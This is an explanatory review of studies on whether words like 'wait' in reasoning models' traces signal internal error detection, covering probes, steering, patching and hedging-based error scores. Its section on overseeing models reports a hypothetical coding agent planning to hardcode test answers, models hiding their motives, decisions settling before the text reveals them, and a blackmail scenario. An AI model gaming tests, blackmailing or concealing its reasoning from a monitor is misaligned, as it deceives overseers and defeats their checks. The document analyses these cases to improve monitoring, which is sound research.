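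$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}}, \qquad P(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}\Big(W \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

This probe predicted R1's final choice on MMLU with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over positions in the traces. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached 31.9%, not far above chance. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, but that control proves little, since no probe could learn real answers from random labels. The probe's small size is better evidence that it was reading R1's answer, because such a small classifier could hardly store the facts needed for 57 subjects.

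On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers identified the final choice early, and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure the gap between the probe and the monitor by how fast each improves over the trace:

$$\text{gap} = |\,\text{slope of probe accuracy} - \text{slope of monitor accuracy}\,|$$

For example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a trace and the monitor's rises from 25% to 90%. The slopes over the whole trace are 0.10 and 0.65, a gap of 0.55.

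| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap near zero means that the probe and the monitor improved at about the same pace. The probe may still have performed better throughout, because the gap measures only the difference in their rates of improvement. Part of the large gap on MMLU may also come from the monitor's instructions, which told it to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early. A monitor instructed to guess earlier from the same text might have caught up sooner.

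In one MMLU trace, R1 answers a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigns option B a probability of over 90% before the reasoning starts. R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stays the same.

### Doubt about the question and doubt about the step

Boppana and colleagues then examined "inflection points", which Gemini labelled as backtracks, realisations ("aha" moments) or reconsiderations. They compared two groups of MMLU responses. In the confident group, the probe assigned one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. This group contained 215 of R1's 522 responses and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

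| Per 100 steps | R1, confident | R1, other | GPT-OSS, confident | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realisations | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracks | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| All inflections | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, inflections occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The counts support a milder claim, that inflections were about twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident. R1's overall rate was 3.8 inflections per 100 steps, which implies that responses where the probe stayed confident accounted for about 28% of its steps and 15% of its inflections. The other responses did not all contain large shifts, because a response went into that group if the probe's confidence was ever below 90%, even if the probe favoured the same answer throughout.

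Harder questions could produce both the lower confidence and the extra inflections. The labels also leave out the most doubtful cases. Gemini was instructed to flag "only genuine course changes", so a "wait" that led nowhere would often not have counted, and the result may not hold for uses of "wait" in general.

A stricter test is whether inflections and belief shifts happen at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift when the probability of the leading answer changed by 20% between two steps, and looked for inflections within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, the figures were 59% after a shift and 35% without one, but on GPQA-Diamond inflections were less likely after a shift. In some comparisons, GPT-OSS's inflections came before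 the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the window length and the threshold for a shift. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between inflections and shifts.

This difference in timing affects whether a marker counts as a report. If doubt is only more common in uncertain responses, a "wait" is evidence that the model is having difficulty with the question, but not that the previous step is wrong. The word reports a particular error only if the internal change comes first and makes the word more likely soon afterwards. If the word comes first and the internal change follows, the word looks more like a prompt to re-check, since the re-check may have produced the new belief.

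Some individual traces fit the stronger reading. In a question about Python 3, the probe initially gives about 90% confidence to an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1's trace mentions the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction move away from that answer at about the same point.

The inconsistent timing is compatible with Kou and colleagues' finding that OLMo-3 writes "wait" more often after planted arithmetic errors than after correct steps. The output of a probe for the final choice among four options may not change when a model makes or fixes an error. The two studies measure different internal events, and nobody has yet run Boppana and colleagues' timing test with a probe for the correctness of each step.

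### Hesitation after the answer has settled

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average closer to the middle of the trace than the end. After the jump, hedging and re-checking were still frequent, even though the forced answer hardly changed.

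This seems to conflict with the low rate of inflections in Boppana and colleagues' confident responses. But Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, which probably removed many of the easy questions that produce confident responses. They also found that the model really did change its mind before the jump, abandoning confident guesses in many traces. A steady answer after the jump doesn't show that the model would have ignored a failed check.

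*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports that "wait" appeared both before and after similar jumps in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. When it came before a jump, the model tended to reconsider or extend its reasoning, and when it came after, the model mostly re-checked a decision it had already made. The model gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.75% at the start of a paragraph in traces that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 15.40% in traces that ended in a right one. The word therefore carries some information about the outcome, though problem difficulty could also explain the difference.

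*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) examined the hidden states just before the word "wait" in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It found features associated with starting over, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. Several internal states can apparently lead to "wait", and not all of them involve a suspected mistake.

The text can also lag behind the decision when an agent chooses an action instead of an answer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared when forced choices settled with when the model explicitly committed to an action in its reasoning. The forced choice settled first in 99.87% of 753 decisions, with a median lead of 523 tokens. An overseer who relies on the text will therefore usually learn of a decision after it has settled.

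### Changing an answer without words

Some models can reverse an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. Its developers trained it to stop after varying numbers of passes, so researchers can read off the answer it would give after each pass.

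The model ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-choice questions, and each question was repeated with its options in 25 different orders. A reversal counted if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, then another led for at least three and was the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of instances when all the wrong options were plausible. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first settled on "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

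In 72% of the reversals, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with about a third expected by chance. It ended on the correct answer in 52% of reversals. Accuracy was 34% higher in instances with a reversal than in instances without one.

Cui and Ye describe this as the ability "to be wrong, notice, and recover". The model does reverse its answers, but "notice" is an interpretation. The model may match words roughly in the early passes and finish the computation in the later ones, with no separate signal that its first answer was wrong. The result shows that changing course doesn't require hesitation words, but it comes from one small model that had no opportunity to write "wait", so it doesn't show that ordinary reasoning models change course in the same way.

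Related evidence comes from models that do write traces. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. The three distilled R1 models it tested recovered silently in 55–78% of cases, reaching the right answer while leaving the error uncorrected in the text, and explicitly corrected the error in under 6%. Qwen3-4B recovered explicitly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%. The paper argues that memorised answers and bypassing the trace do not fully explain the silent recoveries. For the R1 models, at least, the lack of a correction in the text was a poor sign that the error had misled them.

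### Readable information need not be used

A probe shows that information can be extracted from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. When a model has written 17 × 4 = 58, its hidden states may represent all three numbers, which is enough to detect the mistake. A powerful enough probe could do the multiplication itself, even if nothing in the model ever does. Simple probes are less likely to do this, but the signal they find can still have no effect on what the model writes next. Yuan and colleagues call their signal "diagnostic, not causal" after several attempts to improve answers with it failed.

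A failed probe is also ambiguous, since the hidden states may lack the information or the probe may be unable to detect it. In Boppana and colleagues' study, the linear probe recovered almost nothing about R1's final choice from the same hidden states in which the attention probe found it. A probe's design can even reverse a result. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same layers of the same model. One usually gave better scores to traces ruined by a single step than to failed traces that could still have recovered, and the other usually did the opposite.

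Researchers could link probes to hesitation more directly by testing them at every intermediate answer, including those the model doesn't question. They would record the probe's estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong and the probability the model gives to "wait" as the next word, then compare attempts at the same problem. If the two rose together, the word would at least be correlated with the internal signal, but both might depend on something else, such as an unusual phrase or an awkward number. To find out whether the signal produces the word, researchers would have to change the signal without changing the text.

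## What happens when internal states are altered

An error signal that a probe finds in a model's hidden states might lead the model to write "wait", to correct the mistake, to do both or to do neither. To find out, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and leave the text alone. If they could remove the signal after wrong steps, there would be four possible outcomes:

| After removing the signal | Fewer corrections | As many corrections |
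|---|---|---|
| Fewer "waits" | It produces both | It produces only the word |
| As many "waits" | It produces only the correction | It produces neither, or the model has a second copy of it |

### Computing and checking a direction

The most common method is steering. Researchers collect hidden states from a set $B$ of places where some behaviour is about to occur and a set $C$ of comparison places, then subtract one average from the other. They add the resulting direction $v$ to the model's hidden states as it writes:

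$$v = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} h_i - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} h_i, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour.

The direction captures every average difference between the two sets, including differences the researchers didn't intend. Comparing places just before "wait" with other places gives a direction for whatever precedes "wait", which could be an error, a hard question or the end of a paragraph. To get a direction for errors, researchers would have to compare states after wrong steps with states after matching right ones, as in the paired passages that Kou and colleagues used. The three studies of "wait" and backtracking described next did not make that comparison.

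Steering experiments also need controls. Steering with a random direction of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Multiplying the original steering direction by the model's output matrix shows whether it directly makes the word "wait" more likely. Researchers need to measure accuracy as well as word counts, since a model can produce more words of hesitation without correcting more errors.

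### Directions that lead to "wait"

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied what leads R1-Distill-Llama-8B to backtrack. GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in 300 of the model's traces. The researchers ran both the model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, over these traces and computed a direction from each model's activations. The most effective directions came from 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

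The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean they were parallel). Adding either one made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither had this effect on the base model. The distilled model had apparently learned to respond to something the base model already represented.

The base model's direction did not directly make the word "wait" more likely. It also had a much larger effect than the control directions, including those for deductive steps and problem setup. But random noise noticeably raised the rate of "wait" while the text stayed coherent, so some hesitation may be a response to any disturbance.

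There is little sign that the direction represents errors. It was present through much of an ordinary trace, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Its timing also fits poorly with an error in the previous sentence, because the model had barely begun that sentence, though an earlier error or a general difficulty could still explain it. Strong steering also made the keyword a less reliable sign of backtracking. GPT-4o labeled 63% of sentences containing the keyword as backtracking when the model was not steered, and 48% when it was strongly steered.

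*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* used a crosscoder on the same pair of models. A crosscoder breaks the hidden states of two related models into a shared list of features. The researchers estimated how much each of 32,768 features affected the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared, and examined the 50 features that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

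*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* reports that strengthening features that raised the probability of "wait" often produced only a repeated "WaitWait...". Some features that lowered it had other effects, such as making the model return to its first approach or repeat "I don't know". Those examples came from a single problem, but the paper also reports tests of four features on 100 MATH-500 problems where the model had originally scored 81%. Accuracy was 79–84% with the three features that lowered the probability of "wait" and fell to 61% with the one that raised it. All four made the traces longer, so longer traces did not mean better checking.

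A feature can also look like part of reasoning when it only detects certain words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few tokens associated with these features into non-reasoning text activated 45–90% of them. They point out that strengthening a feature for "wait" could make a model write the word more often even if the feature doesn't represent reflection.

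### Turning reflection up and down

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, made a more careful comparison. They took the hidden state at the token just before "wait" and compared it with the state at the same token, often a full stop, where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. This removes differences that come from the token itself. Strengthening or weakening the resulting direction in two R1-Distill models changed both accuracy and length:

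| Accuracy (average tokens) | Normal | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.1% (4,755) | 87.4% (9,458) | 83.2% (3,716) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.5% (8,959) | 91.2% (2,439) |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.2% (6,118) | 33.5% (8,132) | 27.3% (5,229) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.8% (4,558) | 58.2% (5,684) | 52.9% (3,319) |

Longer traces alone don't explain the gains. When the researchers instead added "wait" to make the 7B model continue, its AIME traces grew to 9,629 tokens and its accuracy was 54.5%. The direction also differed greatly from the model's representation of the word "wait", so it seems to affect more than vocabulary.

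Even so, the direction represents reflection in general, whatever prompted it. In the trace that Zhu and colleagues print to illustrate their method, the model first writes "Wait, division by zero?", which is a real obstacle. Later it writes "Wait a minute" and visualises the problem to check an answer it already has. The method averages both kinds of reflection together. Since most of the markers in earlier studies followed correct work, the average may mainly represent routine re-checking.

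The direction also raised accuracy in models that rarely reflect. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH-500 while its responses doubled in length. Some of this gain could come from writing out more of the solution, which helps even if the model never detects a mistake. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering suppressed reflection more easily than it induced it, and that explicit instructions to reflect worked better than steering.

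### Restarting after going off topic

Mistakes caused by steering a model's activations allow a closer test of whether an internal signal produces the words of doubt. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, towards unrelated topics while it answered questions. In one case it began explaining probability in terms of standing and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The model explicitly restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses and in none of the 7,892 unsteered responses.

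To find features involved in this, the researchers compared answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with the wrong questions, so the selection didn't depend on the word "wait". Setting the 26 features they found to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses. Setting comparable random features to zero did not reduce successful restarts. This is good evidence that something related to being off topic helps produce the words, although three-quarters of the restarts remained. The features were also mixed, with about half more active when the answer was on topic.

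When McKenzie and colleagues gave the derailed text to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, it restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. Reading the off-topic text was therefore enough to cause a restart, even with no steering to detect. This is still compatible with error monitoring, since the text may have caused the restart by changing the model's internal state.

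McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples that acknowledged going off topic and then answered properly. Training on more of these examples made the model restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. They tried only one training recipe, and the continuing disturbance may have limited how much any restart could help.

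### Right answers after wrong traces

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* examines the opposite case, where a model corrects a mistake without saying so. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a reasoning trace and stopped right after a false calculation. The tested model continued the trace, then wrote a separate final answer with a short worked solution. In a "hidden" recovery, the trace reaches a wrong answer but the final answer is right.

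In the main example, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error is 3 + 4 = 6, and the trace ends with a total of $20. The final answer then shows 3 + 4 = 7 and the correct total of $18, with no acknowledgment that the trace was wrong.

The researchers tried several variants on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often a wrong trace led to a right final answer:

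| Variant | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 30.3% | 3.0% |
| Trace ended right after the error | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Question hidden | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| Final answer begins "Based on my thinking above," | 62.6% | 12.2% |
| Newly written problems | 71.6% | 48.7% |

The newly written problems make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. According to *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, adding "Wait" reduced hidden recoveries because the models more often corrected the error within the trace. But in the printed example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continues after the "Wait" with "that doesn't seem right", repeats the calculation with the wrong 6 and gets $20 again. It then gives $18 in the final answer without expressing doubt.

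The researchers hid the question to test whether the model was ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. The larger model still recovered often, so it didn't need the original question. However, the trace still contained the numbers 3 and 4, and a model that writes out 3 + 4 again will normally get 7, whether or not anything registered the 6 as wrong. The model could therefore have corrected these errors without detecting them.

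The model recovered from its own mistakes much less often than from planted ones. When the researchers planted no error, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces were wrong on 17.5% of the school problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. A model seldom writes 3 + 4 = 6 by itself, so redoing that sum usually fixes the error, but redoing a mistaken plan usually doesn't.

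The researchers computed a direction for this ability, the "critique vector", by averaging the hidden states over the final answer and subtracting the average for normal runs from the average for runs that had recovered from a wrong trace. When they converted the direction into words, "Wait" ranked first for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" ranked first and second for Qwen3-4B. The printed recoveries contain none of these words, which suggests some overlap between correcting an error and expressing doubt.

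But the comparison doesn't separate recovery from the presence of a wrong trace. A classifier trained on it labelled almost all real recoveries correctly, but also labelled 64–68% of failed runs as recoveries. Another classifier, trained to distinguish recovered runs from failed ones, reached AUROCs of 0.89–0.99 on school problems. It used hidden states from the final answer, where the model was already writing the correction, so it may have detected the result of a recovery rather than its cause.

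Steering gives better evidence of a causal effect. On problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% when the researchers added the critique vector, and fell to just above 50% when they subtracted it. The vector also made all four models 1.8–2.5 percentage points more accurate at checking a standard set of written mathematical solutions for mistakes. The control, the model's input representation of the word "wrong", had small and inconsistent effects. A random direction of the same size would be a stricter control, because random directions did well when Zhao and colleagues steered models towards or away from a written step.

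The benefit was small without planted errors. Adding the vector changed accuracy on MATH-500 by between −0.2 and +1.4 points, and on each AIME by at most two problems out of 30. The vector may make models more likely to redo simple arithmetic, which helps more with planted arithmetic errors than with misunderstood problems.

### Four attempts to use an error signal

Yuan and colleagues got much less from their own error signal. Although their probe predicted wrong traces well, none of four interventions clearly improved reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen2.5-7B:

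| Intervention | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the error direction during writing | −6 to +3 points | 0 to +4 points |
| Choosing the trace with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% (majority vote: 75%) | 70% (majority vote: 75%) |
| Retrying every answer | −3 points | −3 points |
| Mixing in equal parts of a correct trace's hidden states | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how the computation is going but does not cause it. The results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, each for a different reason.

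They steered by subtracting the part of each hidden state that pointed in the error direction $\hat{w}$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the signal, and higher values reverse it. If the signal works as an alarm, removing it should stop the warning without correcting the mistake. A test of whether the signal leads to corrections would strengthen it and look for more re-checking, or remove it and see whether existing corrections disappear. The critique vector experiment came closer to this test by adding a direction associated with recovery. Qwen2.5-3B also almost never hedged, so there was little hesitation to change.

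Choosing among 12 traces requires a probe that can rank attempts at the same problem. Majority voting did better than the probe, although about nine in ten problems had at least one correct trace to choose. This fits Bulut's finding that a probe can score well across problems mainly by recognising hard ones. If that happened here, the probe would choose poorly because its signal contains little information about the particular attempt.

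The three-point loss from retrying is not evidence about the signal, because the models retried every answer. When the probe chose between the first and second answers, accuracy stayed the same. Even when the researchers triggered a retry only for answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by just one point. The models were limited mainly by their ability to repair mistakes, so a better error signal would hardly have helped.

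The fourth intervention, activation patching, copies hidden states from one run into another. It had the largest effect, but the effect depends on the patching method. Mixing equal parts of the states from a right and a wrong trace ruined both models' answers, whereas replacing the states completely left the 7B model's accuracy at 33%. A mixture of two traces may be unlike anything the model normally computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) names such unnatural states as one of the main risks of patching and recommends control patches from unrelated states. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but these percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the model solved just two more.

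*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses a more precise method. It patches one token at one layer, from correct runs into wrong ones and the reverse, and uses control patches to test whether any change would have the same effect. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly narrow patch on Gemma 3 27B. The model answered factual questions, then judged whether its answers were right. When the researchers scrambled its internal representation of the answer, its sensitivity to errors fell from a $d'$ of 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the hidden state at a single token, the line break after the answer, raised it to 0.89.

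Probes could also predict the model's judgement from some later tokens, but restoring the hidden states there had no effect, so the model uses only some of the information that a probe can read. Removing only the state at the line break also had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. One failed intervention therefore can't rule out that a model uses an error signal.

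The restored state may have carried the answer itself as well as an evaluation of it, since the scrambling had removed both. The model was answering factual questions and reported errors only when asked, so the result doesn't show that the same signal would interrupt a reasoning trace. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to use this signal for backtracking, but they did not test this.

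Yuan and colleagues' failures therefore show only that their probe's signal was a poor tool for improving two small models that weren't trained to reason at length. Models may still use information about their errors. Yuan and colleagues note that they did not try training a model to act on the signal.

### One mechanism or two

The processes that produce "wait" and those that correct errors seem to be separate but partly connected. If a single mechanism did both, making a model write such words more often should also improve its corrections, and corrections should usually come with the words. Neither holds consistently. McKenzie and colleagues' fine-tuned model restarted more often without succeeding more often, and one feature that promoted "wait" lowered accuracy by 20 points. Distilled R1 models often replaced a wrong sum with the right one without any sign of doubt.

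Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma correctly judged one of its answers to be wrong, it changed the answer 97% of the time, but only about a third of the changes produced the right answer. This suggests that detecting an error can prompt a model to change its answer, but correcting the error depends on whether the model can recall or work out the right answer.

Internal error signals and expressions of doubt are also connected. Removing features related to being off topic made explicit restarts rarer, and in one model the critique vector pointed towards "Wait". An error signal may be one of several causes of hesitation, along with a hard question or a habit of checking before answering. That would explain why OLMo-3 wrote "wait" after nearly three-quarters of the planted errors and also after a quarter of the correct passages. But the evidence comes from different models and kinds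 of mistake, so the balance between these causes could vary between models.

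## What this means for overseeing models by reading their reasoning

An overseer who sees "wait" in a trace usually can't tell whether the model detected a possible error or produced a learned phrase. The overseer can therefore trust an answer too much because the trace looks self-critical, or dismiss a real warning as a mannerism.

The tests give little reason to trust a trace more because it is full of phrases like "let me double-check," and such a trace may be less safe than a plain one. Most of the re-checks that Kang and colleagues studied changed nothing, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found more late backtracking in traces that failed. But ignoring these phrases would lose information, since the trained OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about three times as often after planted errors as after correct steps.

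How much weight the word deserves depends on what is at stake. Suppose that checking a step costs one unit and always reveals an error, and that a missed error costs $M$ units. Checking then pays when

$$P(\text{error}) \times M > 1$$

If 5% of steps are wrong, as in the earlier example, OLMo-3's hit and false-alarm rates imply that a check is worthwhile when $M$ is above these values:

| OLMo-3 7B | Step followed by "wait" | Step not followed by "wait" |
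|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9 | 30 |
| After RL-Zero | 8 | 55 |

With the trained model, an overseer should check only the steps followed by "wait" if a missed error does between 8 and 55 units of harm. Below that range no step is worth checking, and above it every step is. In practice the range is probably narrower, because planted errors should be easier for a model to notice than its own errors.

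### Errors and misconduct

Overseers also read traces to catch misconduct, such as cheating on a task or deceiving a user, and hesitation words matter less for this purpose. For example, a coding agent might write, "Wait, the tests only use three inputs, so I can just return those three answers." The "wait" may be habit, but the rest of the sentence describes a plan to cheat, which an overseer can compare with the code that follows.

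A model can also misbehave without expressing hesitation, so a system that sends only hesitant traces to a human reader might catch many wrong answers but would miss a calmly written plan to cheat. An ethical concern in the trace doesn't mean that the model will hold back, since some of the concerns that Macar and colleagues inserted in their blackmail scenario had little effect on the decision.

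Some of the evidence about errors also applies to misconduct. Models sometimes followed misleading hints without mentioning them, so a trace can presumably omit a motive too. Agents' decisions also tended to settle before the text stated them, so a monitor may detect a bad decision late. These are reasons not to treat a clean trace as proof of good conduct, but they don't make a plainly stated plan to misbehave any less alarming.

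### Scores built from words of doubt

Several research groups have turned words of doubt into a score for how likely an answer is to be wrong. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, compare how often a trace hedges with how often it checks:

$$\text{hedge-to-verify ratio} = \frac{\text{number of hedging words}}{\text{number of verifying words} + 1}$$

A high ratio of hedging to verifying words is meant to suggest doubt that the model left unresolved, because "maybe" expresses doubt and "let me check" acts on it. A trace with six hedging words and two verifying words scores 6/(2 + 1) = 2. Four more verifying words would lower the score to 6/7, or about 0.86, whether or not the model carried out the extra checks. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but haven't tested how much it matters.

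Each tested model gets its own lists of hedging and verifying phrases. The researchers first asked four language models for words people use when unsure and words people use when testing an answer. They kept the words that most of the four agreed on and removed outliers, including "hmm", which had appeared among the verifying words. Then they collected phrases of up to three words that appeared in at least nine of 90 traces from each tested model, and sorted them by whether their meaning was closer to hedging or to verifying.

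SELFDOUBT's full score combines the ratio with the confidence that the model states when asked. The researchers tested it on seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, which makes 21 combinations:

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ratio and stated confidence (SELFDOUBT) | 0.79 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.78 |
| Ratio alone | 0.75 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.75 |
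| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.74 |
| Trace length alone | 0.70 |

The ratio does well for something so simple, but SELFDOUBT's small lead over trace length with stated confidence could be due to chance.

A trace with no hedging words was the best sign of a right answer. A quarter of the traces had none, and 96.1% of those ended correctly, compared with about 80% of all traces. These figures imply that traces with at least one hedging word were still right about three-quarters of the time, so finding a hedging word was much less informative than finding none.

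Pandey and colleagues suggest that the true accuracy of hedge-free traces is 99.4%, because they attribute 46 of the 54 apparent errors to bad answer keys, grading faults or ambiguous questions. But one person made these judgements, and only for hedge-free answers that the benchmark had marked wrong. Reviewing the other traces in the same way would have raised their accuracy too.

Models also differed greatly in how often their traces contained no hedging words. Over half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces had none, compared with 4% of Qwen3 4B's. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven traces without hedging words, and three of them were marked wrong. For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the researchers could read only the provider's summary of the reasoning, so a missing "maybe" may mean only that the summary left it out.

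A lack of hedging is much less reassuring in final answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so applying SELFDOUBT's rule of accepting whatever shows no doubt would have meant accepting most of the errors. Unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time and hedged ones 64.0%, and hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

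*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual words in traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models correctly answered about 70% of the competition problems in Omni-MATH and about 9% of the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam. On both tests, traces containing "guess", "stuck" or "hard" ended in a right answer less often than average.

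General hedging was a weaker sign of a wrong answer. On Omni-MATH, the correlation between accuracy and the share of sentences with a hedge was −0.24 for R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was −0.10 and −0.04. The largest of these accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. "Stuck" may be a better sign than "perhaps" because it describes how the attempt is going, while "perhaps" can introduce any new idea.

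### Trace length as a rival

A monitor can count a trace's tokens and ignore its words. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that longer traces were more likely to end in a wrong answer. On average across ten sets of questions, length predicted errors almost as well as the models' stated confidence. Adding the two measures predicted errors best in 110 of 120 comparisons using the larger models.

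Trace length is also a limited guide to whether an answer is wrong. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but that the lengths overlapped too much to judge a single trace. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that length predicted accuracy on Omni-MATH but not at all on Humanity's Last Exam. Length may now predict accuracy on that exam too, since it is no longer too hard for models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable scored 74.2% on it with tools.

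Devic and colleagues believe length becomes a useful signal of errors only through reasoning training. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On MATH-500, length predicted errors about equally well in models with and without such training, with average AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.878. Length also transferred worst of the signals the paper measured, losing 0.08 to 0.22 AUROC in every model when the type of question changed.

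### Predicting errors without reporting them

A word can predict errors even if errors don't cause the model to write it. The simplest explanation is that hard questions lead to both more hedging and more mistakes. SELFDOUBT scores only one trace per question, so Bulut's argument about probes also applies to it, and its AUROC can't show that the words are related to mistakes in a particular attempt.

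The subject of a question can have the same effect. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that "equation", "substitute" and "coefficient" went with higher accuracy, which they attribute to the models being better at the mathematical questions in Humanity's Last Exam. "Coefficient" predicts success in the same statistical sense that "possibly" predicts failure, even though it doesn't express confidence.

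A further route runs through what Devic and colleagues call forking tokens. These are tokens that tend to appear where the model was very unsure what to write next, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a model gives "So" a 40% probability of being the next token, and "Now" and "Wait" 30% each. The entropy is 1.57 bits. If it gives "So" 98% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.16 bits. In one reasoning model, "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" tended to appear at high-entropy points. The number of forking tokens predicted errors, and so did the number of times the token with the highest average entropy appeared.

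A model can be unsure how to continue without suspecting an error in its last step. If there were three good ways to go on from 408, entropy would be high and the model would sometimes write "Wait", even though nothing was wrong. Hard problems presumably contain more of these open choices, and longer traces have more places where they can occur. Devic and colleagues found that length still predicted errors after they controlled for difficulty, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. But the model's uncertainty about what to write next could explain much of the rest.

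Researchers are inconsistent in how they interpret tentative language. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which had models classify remarks from school lessons, found more of it in reasoning that led to wrong answers. The paper calls this language "filler" in one place and "a degree of successful calibration" in another, and the difference in frequency is consistent with both interpretations.

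*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) provides better evidence, using a regression that controls for trace length, model and problem. On a set of abstract puzzles, hedging was still denser in wrong attempts. On another task, the difference was in the same direction but could easily have been chance. The density of self-corrections did not differ clearly between right and wrong attempts on either task. So hedging can carry some information about the attempt itself, though perhaps not in every domain, and even this result doesn't show that the hedges followed the mistakes.

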